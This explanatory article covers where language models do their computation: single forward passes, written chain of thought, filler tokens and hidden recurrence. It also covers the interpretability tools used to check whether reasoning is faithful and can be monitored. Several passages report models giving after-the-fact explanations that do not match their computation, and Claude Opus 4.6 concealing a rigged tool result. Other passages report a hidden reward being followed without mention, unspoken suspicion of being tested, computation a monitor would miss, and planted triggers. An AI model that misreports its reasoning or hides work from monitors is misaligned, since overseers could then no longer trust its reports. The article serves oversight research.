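# Where language models compute before they answer: written reasoning, hidden recurrence, filler positions and multi-model pipelines

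## How a language model turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude build a reply by repeating that computation, adding one piece each time. Since 2024, the leading models have also written out reasoning, sometimes pages of it, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors read this reasoning, called the model's chain of thought, to catch errors and misconduct. How much they can learn from it depends on where the computation that produces an answer happens. Some of that computation may happen in the written text, but some happens in layers of arithmetic that produce no text, and engineers have found several ways to add more of this unwritten computation.

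A small puzzle makes the places easy to compare. Take a table that sends each digit to another digit:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Starting at 3 and applying the table six times gives the path 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7, so the answer is 7. Each lookup depends on the digit the previous one produced, and anyone can check whether a given digit is on the path.

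### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before the model runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The splits differ from model to model. We assume here that every digit is one token.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to a guess on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The weights, the numbers that define the layers, come from training and stay fixed while the model answers.

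Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, both parts read from a running vector and add their results to it. Information that layer 5 adds can therefore still be available at layer 40.

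In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In the puzzle, a position that holds 3 might perform one lookup by producing a query that matches the key at the table entry for 3 and getting back a value that encodes 8, though real models need not do it so neatly. A position can never read from later positions, a restriction called the causal mask.

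After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the model computes a prediction at every input position, although only the prediction at the last position determines the next token of the reply.

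### One token at a time

To produce text, the serving program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different replies. The same procedure produces both reasoning tokens and answer tokens.

Because of the causal mask, a new token cannot change the hidden states at earlier positions. The program therefore keeps the keys and values of those positions in memory, called the KV cache, and sends only the newest position through the layers. This takes much less arithmetic than running the whole text through the model for each new token.

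Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens alone, so it is not a private notebook. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The comparison seems right about information, but it understates how much computation carries over. The person starts each interval with only the board, while the model at each new position can read what its layers have already computed at every earlier position. The model might work out the 8 at an ordinary word in the question and use it several tokens later, without that 8 ever appearing in the text.

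The cache cannot send a later layer's result back to an earlier layer. The keys and values at layer 20 come from what the layers below computed, and only layer 20 at later positions uses them. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information gets from later layers to earlier ones only through a token that the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, bases much of its argument on this restriction.

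### Depth, width and information

"More computation before the answer" can mean three quite different things, and arguments about hidden reasoning go wrong when they run them together.

Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. The hidden state at position i after layer l, written h(i, l), depends only on the states h(j, l − 1) at positions j up to and including i. Each step in a chain of dependencies therefore moves up one layer, so a forward pass through L layers allows a chain of at most L steps, however long the prompt is.

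Writing a token gets around this limit because the model feeds it back in at the first layer. If the model writes n tokens before its answer, the chain behind the answer can run through (n + 1) × L layers. With 100 layers and five written digits, the chain can run through 600 layers instead of 100. Layers are a rough unit because some designs do more computation per layer than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary operations instead. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest run of these operations that passes through no interpretable step.

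Parallel width is the number of positions at which the model can compute side by side. Extra positions never lengthen the chain, but they can reduce the length that a task requires. The obvious way to solve the puzzle takes six rounds and six lookups, but with more positions it can be solved in three rounds and 22 lookups. In the first round, ten positions each look up where the output of their own entry goes next. This produces a two-step table, which sends 3 to 6, 6 to 4 and 4 to 7, among others. In the second round, ten positions apply the two-step table twice to produce a four-step table, while another position uses the two-step table to get from 3 to 6. In the third round, the four-step table sends 6 to 7. Most of the 22 lookups turn out to be unnecessary, but there is no way to know in advance which ones the path will need.

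So the depth of a task is the depth of the shallowest practical method for solving it, and the way a person solves it is a poor guide to that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth this way, taking the minimum depth over all circuits of a reasonable size. For some problems, complexity theorists believe no shallow shortcut exists.

The remaining resource is the information that passes from one step to the next. A token is a single choice from the vocabulary. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the most information it can carry as the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, though surely not all of them are useful. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), another proposal for passing more information between steps, describes ordinary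 decoding as compressing the entire top-layer state into one symbol. Sampling also discards the alternatives. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 1 a probability of 0.3, and the program draws the 6, the token itself does not record those probabilities.

The narrow channel hardly matters for the puzzle, because a digit needs only 3.3 bits and 17 are available. It would be a bigger problem in a search where the model has to keep track of many partly explored routes at once.

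### Where the work can happen

A venue, in what follows, is any part of a system in which computation can take place before the system gives its answer. Each of these could in principle solve the puzzle:

- The layers of one forward pass: successive layers do successive lookups, and the first token out is 7.
- Written reasoning: the model writes 8, then 6, 1, 4 and 0, and needs only one lookup for each new token.
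- Filler positions: the prompt ends in a row of dots, and the model uses the positions above them to build the two-step and four-step tables side by side.
- Layers run more than once: a block of layers that can do one lookup runs six times within a single forward pass.
- Continuous thoughts: the hidden state that stands for 8 goes back in as the next input, then the one for 6, and no digit appears until the answer. (Some designs use invented tokens for this, which have no meaning in any human language.)
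- Other models in the same system: one model gets from 3 to 1 in three lookups and passes the 1 on, and another model does the remaining three.

A reader who sees only the text would see every step of the written reasoning, a single digit from the pair of models, and only the answer from the other methods. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. Repeating a block adds sequential steps without adding positions. A continuous thought also adds sequential steps, and it carries far more information from one step to the next than a token can.

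### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Suppose the model writes "8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7" and answers 7. It may have used those steps to reach the answer, or it may have computed the 7 before writing the first digit and then added the steps because worked solutions usually look like that.

Levy and colleagues use a number sequence from combinatorics to describe two subtler mismatches, and both also apply to the table. The model could write only 6, 4, 7 and do the lookups in between inside a forward pass. The text would be true but incomplete. Or it could write every digit one too high, as 9, 7, 2, 5, 1, 8, and subtract the one whenever it reads a digit back. The model would be using those tokens to reach its answer, but anyone who took them at face value would misunderstand all of them.

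Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard for it in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, requiring that the model's hidden states encode the content of a stated step and that this encoding help cause the output. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can infer relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given kind of monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline does on cases held back for the test. By that definition, it makes little sense to call a chain of thought monitorable without specifying the monitor and the behaviour.

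Whether the text is faithful doesn't determine whether a monitor can use it to check the answer. Suppose the model solves the puzzle with the doubling trick, in three rounds, and then writes out the six-step path. The path misdescribes how the model reached the answer, but a monitor can still check whether the answer is right by comparing the six digits with the table. Now suppose the puzzle takes 3,000 lookups, and the model writes out and uses every one but misreads the table once. The text faithfully records the model's work, including the mistake, but a weak monitor that loses its place after a few hundred lines will still pass it.

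Published measurements blur the distinction somewhat. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have used faithfulness tests as a stand-in for monitorability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures the two separately, but its faithfulness score comes from an outside predictor, which is given the model's answer and reasoning on one question and tries to guess the model's answer to a slightly altered one. Because the test doesn't examine hidden states, a model could do well on it and still fail the standard of Li and colleagues. It therefore helps to check which meaning of faithfulness a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

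A monitor's usefulness also depends on which text it reads and why the model wrote it. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from the summaries that some providers release instead, and from the explanation shown to the user. A summary can omit the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. If a model could do six lookups silently but writes them out anyway, later training might remove the habit without making its answers less accurate.

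### Tools for looking inside

Text alone cannot settle whether reasoning is faithful, so researchers also examine hidden states, mostly with three tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact, such as whether the path has reached 4, from a hidden state. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), for example, uses logistic regression. The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding step to a hidden state from a middle layer to list the tokens that the state most resembles. In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state or cache entry with one from another run to see whether the output changes.

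For the puzzle, the other run could start at 5, where six lookups lead to 1. If copying a state from that run into the run that starts at 3 changes the answer from 7 to 1, the state was enough in this setting to carry the difference between the two problems. If the answer stays at 7, the relevant information was somewhere else.

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish tools that show what a model represents from tools that show what it uses. A probe that finds a 4 at layer 30 does not show that any later layer uses it. If a patch at the same spot changes the answer, that is better evidence that the model uses the 4, but the patch replaces the whole vector, so something else in the vector may have caused the change.

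## Computation inside a single forward pass

A model that must answer immediately has to find and use every intermediate result in a single pass through its layers. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions that combine two facts, because the missing step is then clear. For example, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" combines the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call the middle term, Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, the bridge entity.

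### Why the first fact has to come early

The digit puzzle's table was in the prompt, where attention can reach it from any layer. Facts learned in training are stored in the weights, and each layer has its own weights, so a given fact may be available only at certain depths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 100-layer model turns states into capitals in layers 45 to 60. Those layers can produce Austin if the model has identified Texas by layer 30. But if it identifies Texas only at layer 70, those layers have already run, and the model would need a second copy of its knowledge of capitals in later layers.

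Language models use several layers to recall even one fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study that traced scores through the network neuron by neuron. In that study, the model processed a one-hop question in four stages, in different layers. Two stages built up and read off information about the entity, and two did the same for the relation. The survey also reports that on two-hop questions, early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it.

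In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues tested whether lateness explains the failures. They took two-hop questions that a model had got wrong and copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it went through the middle layers a second time. In some models, this corrected more than half of the failures. That figure is generous, because they tried many copies for each question and counted it as corrected if any one of them led to the right answer.

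### Telling composition from memory

A right answer doesn't show that the model made both hops. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model could have learned the link directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" must occur together in many documents, and the United States is a reasonable guess even without that association.

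In an earlier study from 2024, the same researchers found substantial evidence for the first hop inside models but only moderate evidence for the second, and larger models improved only on the first hop. For the new test, they excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Among the remaining questions whose separate facts they knew, the best models could answer about 80 percent when the bridge was a country but only about 5 percent when it was a year.

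Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts about fictional people and things, so that the models could not get the answer from memory or a lucky association. The models combined two invented facts well when they wrote out their reasoning, but failed when they did not. Without written reasoning, they could still succeed when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew from ordinary training.

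The mixed condition shows that a model can combine two facts in a single pass, but the other condition shows that knowing both facts isn't enough. One guess is that a bridge entity has to appear in many facts, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer, before the model stores it in a form that a second lookup can use. A name that appears in only two invented facts wouldn't be stored that way. If this guess is right, tests on invented facts understate what models can do with familiar material.

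Later models did much better on familiar material. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a test in which models had to answer multi-hop questions immediately. One example was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few documents are likely to mention both facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 percent of two-hop questions and 18 percent of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 17 and 5 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Filler tokens raised several of these scores.

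Greenblatt also tested models without written reasoning on competition-style math problems of modest difficulty. He reported each model's time horizon, meaning the human solving time of problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every nine months. The human solving times are uncertain because Opus 4.5 estimated them, and the scores come from prompts that repeat the question where that helps.

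A person adds columns of digits one after another, but a model may add them in parallel or have memorised the partial results, so a figure of 3.5 minutes need not correspond to 3.5 minutes of hidden step-by-step thought. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, treat no-CoT capability and serial depth as separate quantities to track. A model's depth is weak evidence of how well training has taught it to use its layers.

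### Finding Texas inside the model

Scores on questions don't show what happens in a model's layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked directly for the bridge entity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's multilayer perceptrons, made of 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name. For any prompt, they could then graph which features increase the activity of which others.

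On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make the answer "Austin" more likely. The model also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps. Some arguments about whether models reason or memorise may therefore be wrong to assume that a model does only one.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a probe could give, because changing one nameable concept produced the answer the hypothesis predicted.

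In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. Its features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

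The method's developers estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to some positions rather than others. The published cases show that such computation occurs, but not how common it is.

### How the model adds, and how it explains adding

The most instructive case is 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku works on the sum along two paths at once:

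- A rough path registers that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and arrives at a sum somewhere around 92.
- An exact path looks only at the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table and yields a sum that ends in 5.

Neither path has the answer. Together they do, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92.

The model also uses the last-digit entry for 6 plus 9 outside explicit arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in an academic citation. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

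The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the computation again using the question's wording from that conversation and found the same rough and exact paths.

The reply correctly explains how to add, but it is very weak evidence of how the model reached this answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, which describe carrying the one. It learns to add through whatever weight adjustments make its answers right, and nothing in that process requires its explanation to match its method. The model may have no usable access to its method, so the mismatch need not mean that it is hiding it.

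An explanation written after the answer can justify it, which is often all the reader wants. But even when every line is correct, the explanation can't show how or why the model reached the answer. Oversight would need to know this, for example to tell whether the model relied on a hint or ignored a tool. Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence, because the answer can at least depend on it.

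*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition differently. It examines three mid-sized models and proposes that they represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add them by a "Clock" method. On a dial with ten marks, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and turns forward 9 marks stops at 5, the last digit of the sum. Height along the helix can keep track of size. The rough and exact paths may be the same mechanism studied with a different tool. Neither description involves writing numbers in columns or carrying a 1.

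### The J-space

Attribution graphs take a lot of interpretation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a quicker method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It lists the words that a hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if all layers wrote in the same format. The J-lens first corrects for the change of format. In the notation used earlier, with L as the last layer, the correction for layer l is the matrix

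J(l) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, l), for positions j at or after i.

Each entry of the matrix J(l) measures how much a small change to one number in the earlier state changes a number in a final state. Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and a thousand prompts, so that the matrix reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say rather than its effect in one context. To read a state, they multiply it by J(l) and apply the unembedding. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens.

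At each layer, the method gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at any position. The J-space is the set of states that combine a small number of these directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in hidden states.

That small part has a large effect on the answers to two-hop questions. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

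To check whether the ant direction simply also encodes some of the number 6, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly as well, at various depths. Swapping the animal took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number.

They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. Without using the lens, they built a second representation of each bridge entity and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so on only 28 percent, even though that part was much larger, and the figure fell to 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

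The clearest example of serial computation in a single pass is (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly. At the final position, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list first, about 71 percent of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, reaches the top about eight percentage points later, and 49 does so only in the last few layers. These three dependent results appear in order across most of the final third of the network. At that rate, a much longer chain would run out of layers, though a model may well use fewer layers per step on other tasks.

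A model can also do work during a pass that is unrelated to the text it is producing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The arithmetic did not appear in the output, so a monitor reading only the output would have missed it.

So a successful swap is good evidence that the model used a concept, but an empty reading is much weaker evidence that it didn't. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed line widths, it breaks the lines in about the right place, which requires some estimate of the character count, yet no number appears in the lens. When the model is asked for the count, numbers do appear, and swapping them changes the answer. The lens can also miss concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings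 from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification fell very little. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it didn't. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

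Anthropic claims somewhat more than this in its plain-language summary. It lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the altered model fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Most of these results also come from Anthropic's tests of its own closed models, although Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

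### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe a hidden state in sentences, which can express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the state and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state closely matches the original.

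The researchers had to first train the pair on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, because early runs without this step sometimes degenerated into garbled text. After this step alone, the reconstructor recovered 30 to 40 percent of the variation in hidden states. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

One of their cases is relevant to after-the-fact explanations. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user the wrong idea of where the number came from. Descriptions of the model's hidden states suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this, since features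 for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem.

Anthropic concedes in its summary that nobody can directly check whether the descriptions are accurate, because nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes. The method therefore relies on reconstruction, but a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, such as naming a historical source that the passage never mentions, and more training didn't reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could only check claims about the input text, not claims about what the model is working out.

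Another problem is that the verbaliser is itself a whole language model and can draw its own inferences, so a plausible description might contain a conclusion that the original model never reached.

Editing the description of a model's hidden state gives firmer evidence. When Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit, the rhyme that ends the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting verse was strange. In another test, hidden instructions contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to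 "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, but the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

The method found more suspicion of being tested than the model expressed in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and looked for descriptions that mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 test sets, more than 5 percent of responses had at least one such description, and in 7 of those 10 the written text never mentioned possibly being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also had one, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model wrote down, since the 50 sampled tokens could easily miss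 the relevant passage.

Reading every token would avoid that, but each description is about 500 tokens long, so this is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some information may also be impossible to describe. A model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their method would catch such a case.

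## Written reasoning tokens and the serial steps they add

When Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, the three steps took up most of the final third of its layers. If a model writes down 21 first, the next pass has 21 in its input and can use all the layers for the remaining two steps.

### From the last layer back to the first

In the digit puzzle, attention at layer 30, say, looks up 3 in the table during the first pass and retrieves 8, which becomes the next token. In the second pass, that token enters at the first layer, and when its vector reaches layer 30, attention uses the same weights to look up 8 and retrieve 6.

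*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing out an intermediate result as resetting its depth to 0. Writing also helps when a model answering a two-hop question identifies Texas only after the layers that turn states into capitals have run. Once the model has written "Texas", those layers run again.

If a model with L layers writes T reasoning tokens before its answer, the longest chain of serial steps grows from L layers to L(T + 1). For a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens, that is about a million. Actual reasoning probably uses far fewer serial steps, because a forward pass lengthens the chain only if it builds on the result of an earlier one, and many tokens just finish a phrase.

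The number of tokens a task requires depends on how much the model can do in one pass. If it can do k lookups per pass, then m lookups take m/k passes, rounded up, and the last pass produces the answer. In the example with six lookups and the answer 7, a model with k = 1 has to write five intermediate digits before it can answer. With k = 3 it only has to write the third digit, 1, and with k = 6 it can answer without writing any intermediate digits.

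*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to k in small transformers. Each input was a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and at each step the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Without written steps, a two-layer model was correct for about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110, regardless of input length. Each model handled more rearrangements than it had layers, presumably because it could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, much as the doubling trick does with lookups.

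### TC0, NC1 and P

Theorists use complexity classes to describe which tasks need written steps. These classes group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length, n.

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The other two classes concern circuits, which are networks of simple gates with no loops. In both, the number of gates may grow only as a power of n, and the difference is in the depth:

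- NC1 allows gates with two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels.
- TC0 allows no growth in depth at all. In exchange, a gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates compute a majority, which means they output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

Majority gates let a circuit count and average over the whole input at once, which is roughly what attention does. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and everything in NC1 is in P. Most theorists believe that P is much larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it, and the two could still turn out to be the same (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

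The digit puzzle in its original form is too easy to separate these classes. Its table sends the ten digits around a single loop, so ten lookups always lead back to the start and only the last digit of the count matters. For example, 3,006 lookups from 3 lead to 7, just as six do. This shortcut disappears if every step has its own table. When each table rearranges the digits, the puzzle includes as a special case the composition of rearrangements of five objects, which David Barrington showed in 1986 to be as hard as any problem in NC1. A program can still solve the puzzle easily by going through the tables in order and remembering one digit.

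### What written steps add in theory

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a TC0 circuit can compute anything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass. Their proof replaces each layer with a block of gates of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. It allows the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues proved a stricter limit for models that keep precision constant and round after every addition, as real hardware does. On long enough inputs, such a model can't even determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

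So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the puzzle with changing tables in one pass at every length. Written steps change this, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Written tokens before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with a very small working memory |
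| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, including the puzzle with changing tables |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof of the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol in the current cell, it adds up all past moves to get the machine's position, attends to the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer for that many tokens in polynomial time, so the written steps don't let it solve problems outside P.

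This construction needs a slightly idealised transformer. Attention splits equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the current position, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state. Li, Liu and colleagues use different assumptions and a simpler method, in which each token is the output of one gate in a circuit, so T tokens are enough for a circuit of T gates. Their result allows different weights for every input length, which no real model has. The "reasoning" in their proof is a string of 0s and 1s that means nothing to a reader without the circuit diagram.

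A very short chain adds little because a circuit can test every possible chain in parallel. If the model writes log₂ n tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible chains, and the circuit can keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Li, Liu and colleagues use this argument to show that, under their assumptions, a transformer that writes a logarithmic number of steps stays within TC0. According to the overview in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), theorists have also proved that multiplication and finding a median take a number of tokens at least proportional to n in transformers where each attention head reads a single position.

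Longer chains keep adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable budget r of at least n steps, where n is the input's length, some problems are solvable with r^1.01 steps but not with r. Any exponent above 1 works in place of 1.01. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines give only a much coarser result, comparing r with r⁹. The proof sharpens this result by padding the input with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps counts as a smaller budget relative to the input's length. If two neighbouring budgets had equal power, padding would extend the equality to larger and larger budgets until it contradicted the coarser result. Unlike the claims about TC0, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

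### What the theorems leave open about trained models

All these results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and some may apply only to inputs far longer than any used in practice. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that an L-layer transformer can't carry out a certain L-step composition of functions. The proof requires the number of attention heads times the dimension times the bits of precision to be at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the input length. If that product is 131,072, which is modest for a large model, the theorem applies to a two-layer transformer only when the input length has more than 1,300 digits.

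In principle, a single pass can do a lot on inputs of realistic length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct transformers that repeat some layers, so that depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculate that, for tasks with a fixed number of internal states, 32 ordinary layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 tokens and 80 layers for about 440,000. If each table in the changing puzzle were one token, an 80-layer model with the right weights could follow hundreds of thousands of tables without writing anything.

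The theorems prove that the right weights exist, but not that training finds them. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that even a single artificial neuron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can compute anything a polynomial-size circuit can if it writes polynomially many steps. Because this result applies equally to one neuron and to a frontier model, it can't explain much about how well the frontier model reasons.

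Experiments on small transformers support the idea that written reasoning helps by adding serial steps. Li, Liu and colleagues trained models to compose rearrangements of five objects, with and without written steps. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more correct results to learn from, they included a condition in which the model had to predict every intermediate result during training but couldn't read those results back. Models in this condition failed at the task, while models with a chain of thought succeeded. Shallow models in the same condition did well on inputs of moderate length when the task was to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 7, which a circuit can do in parallel.

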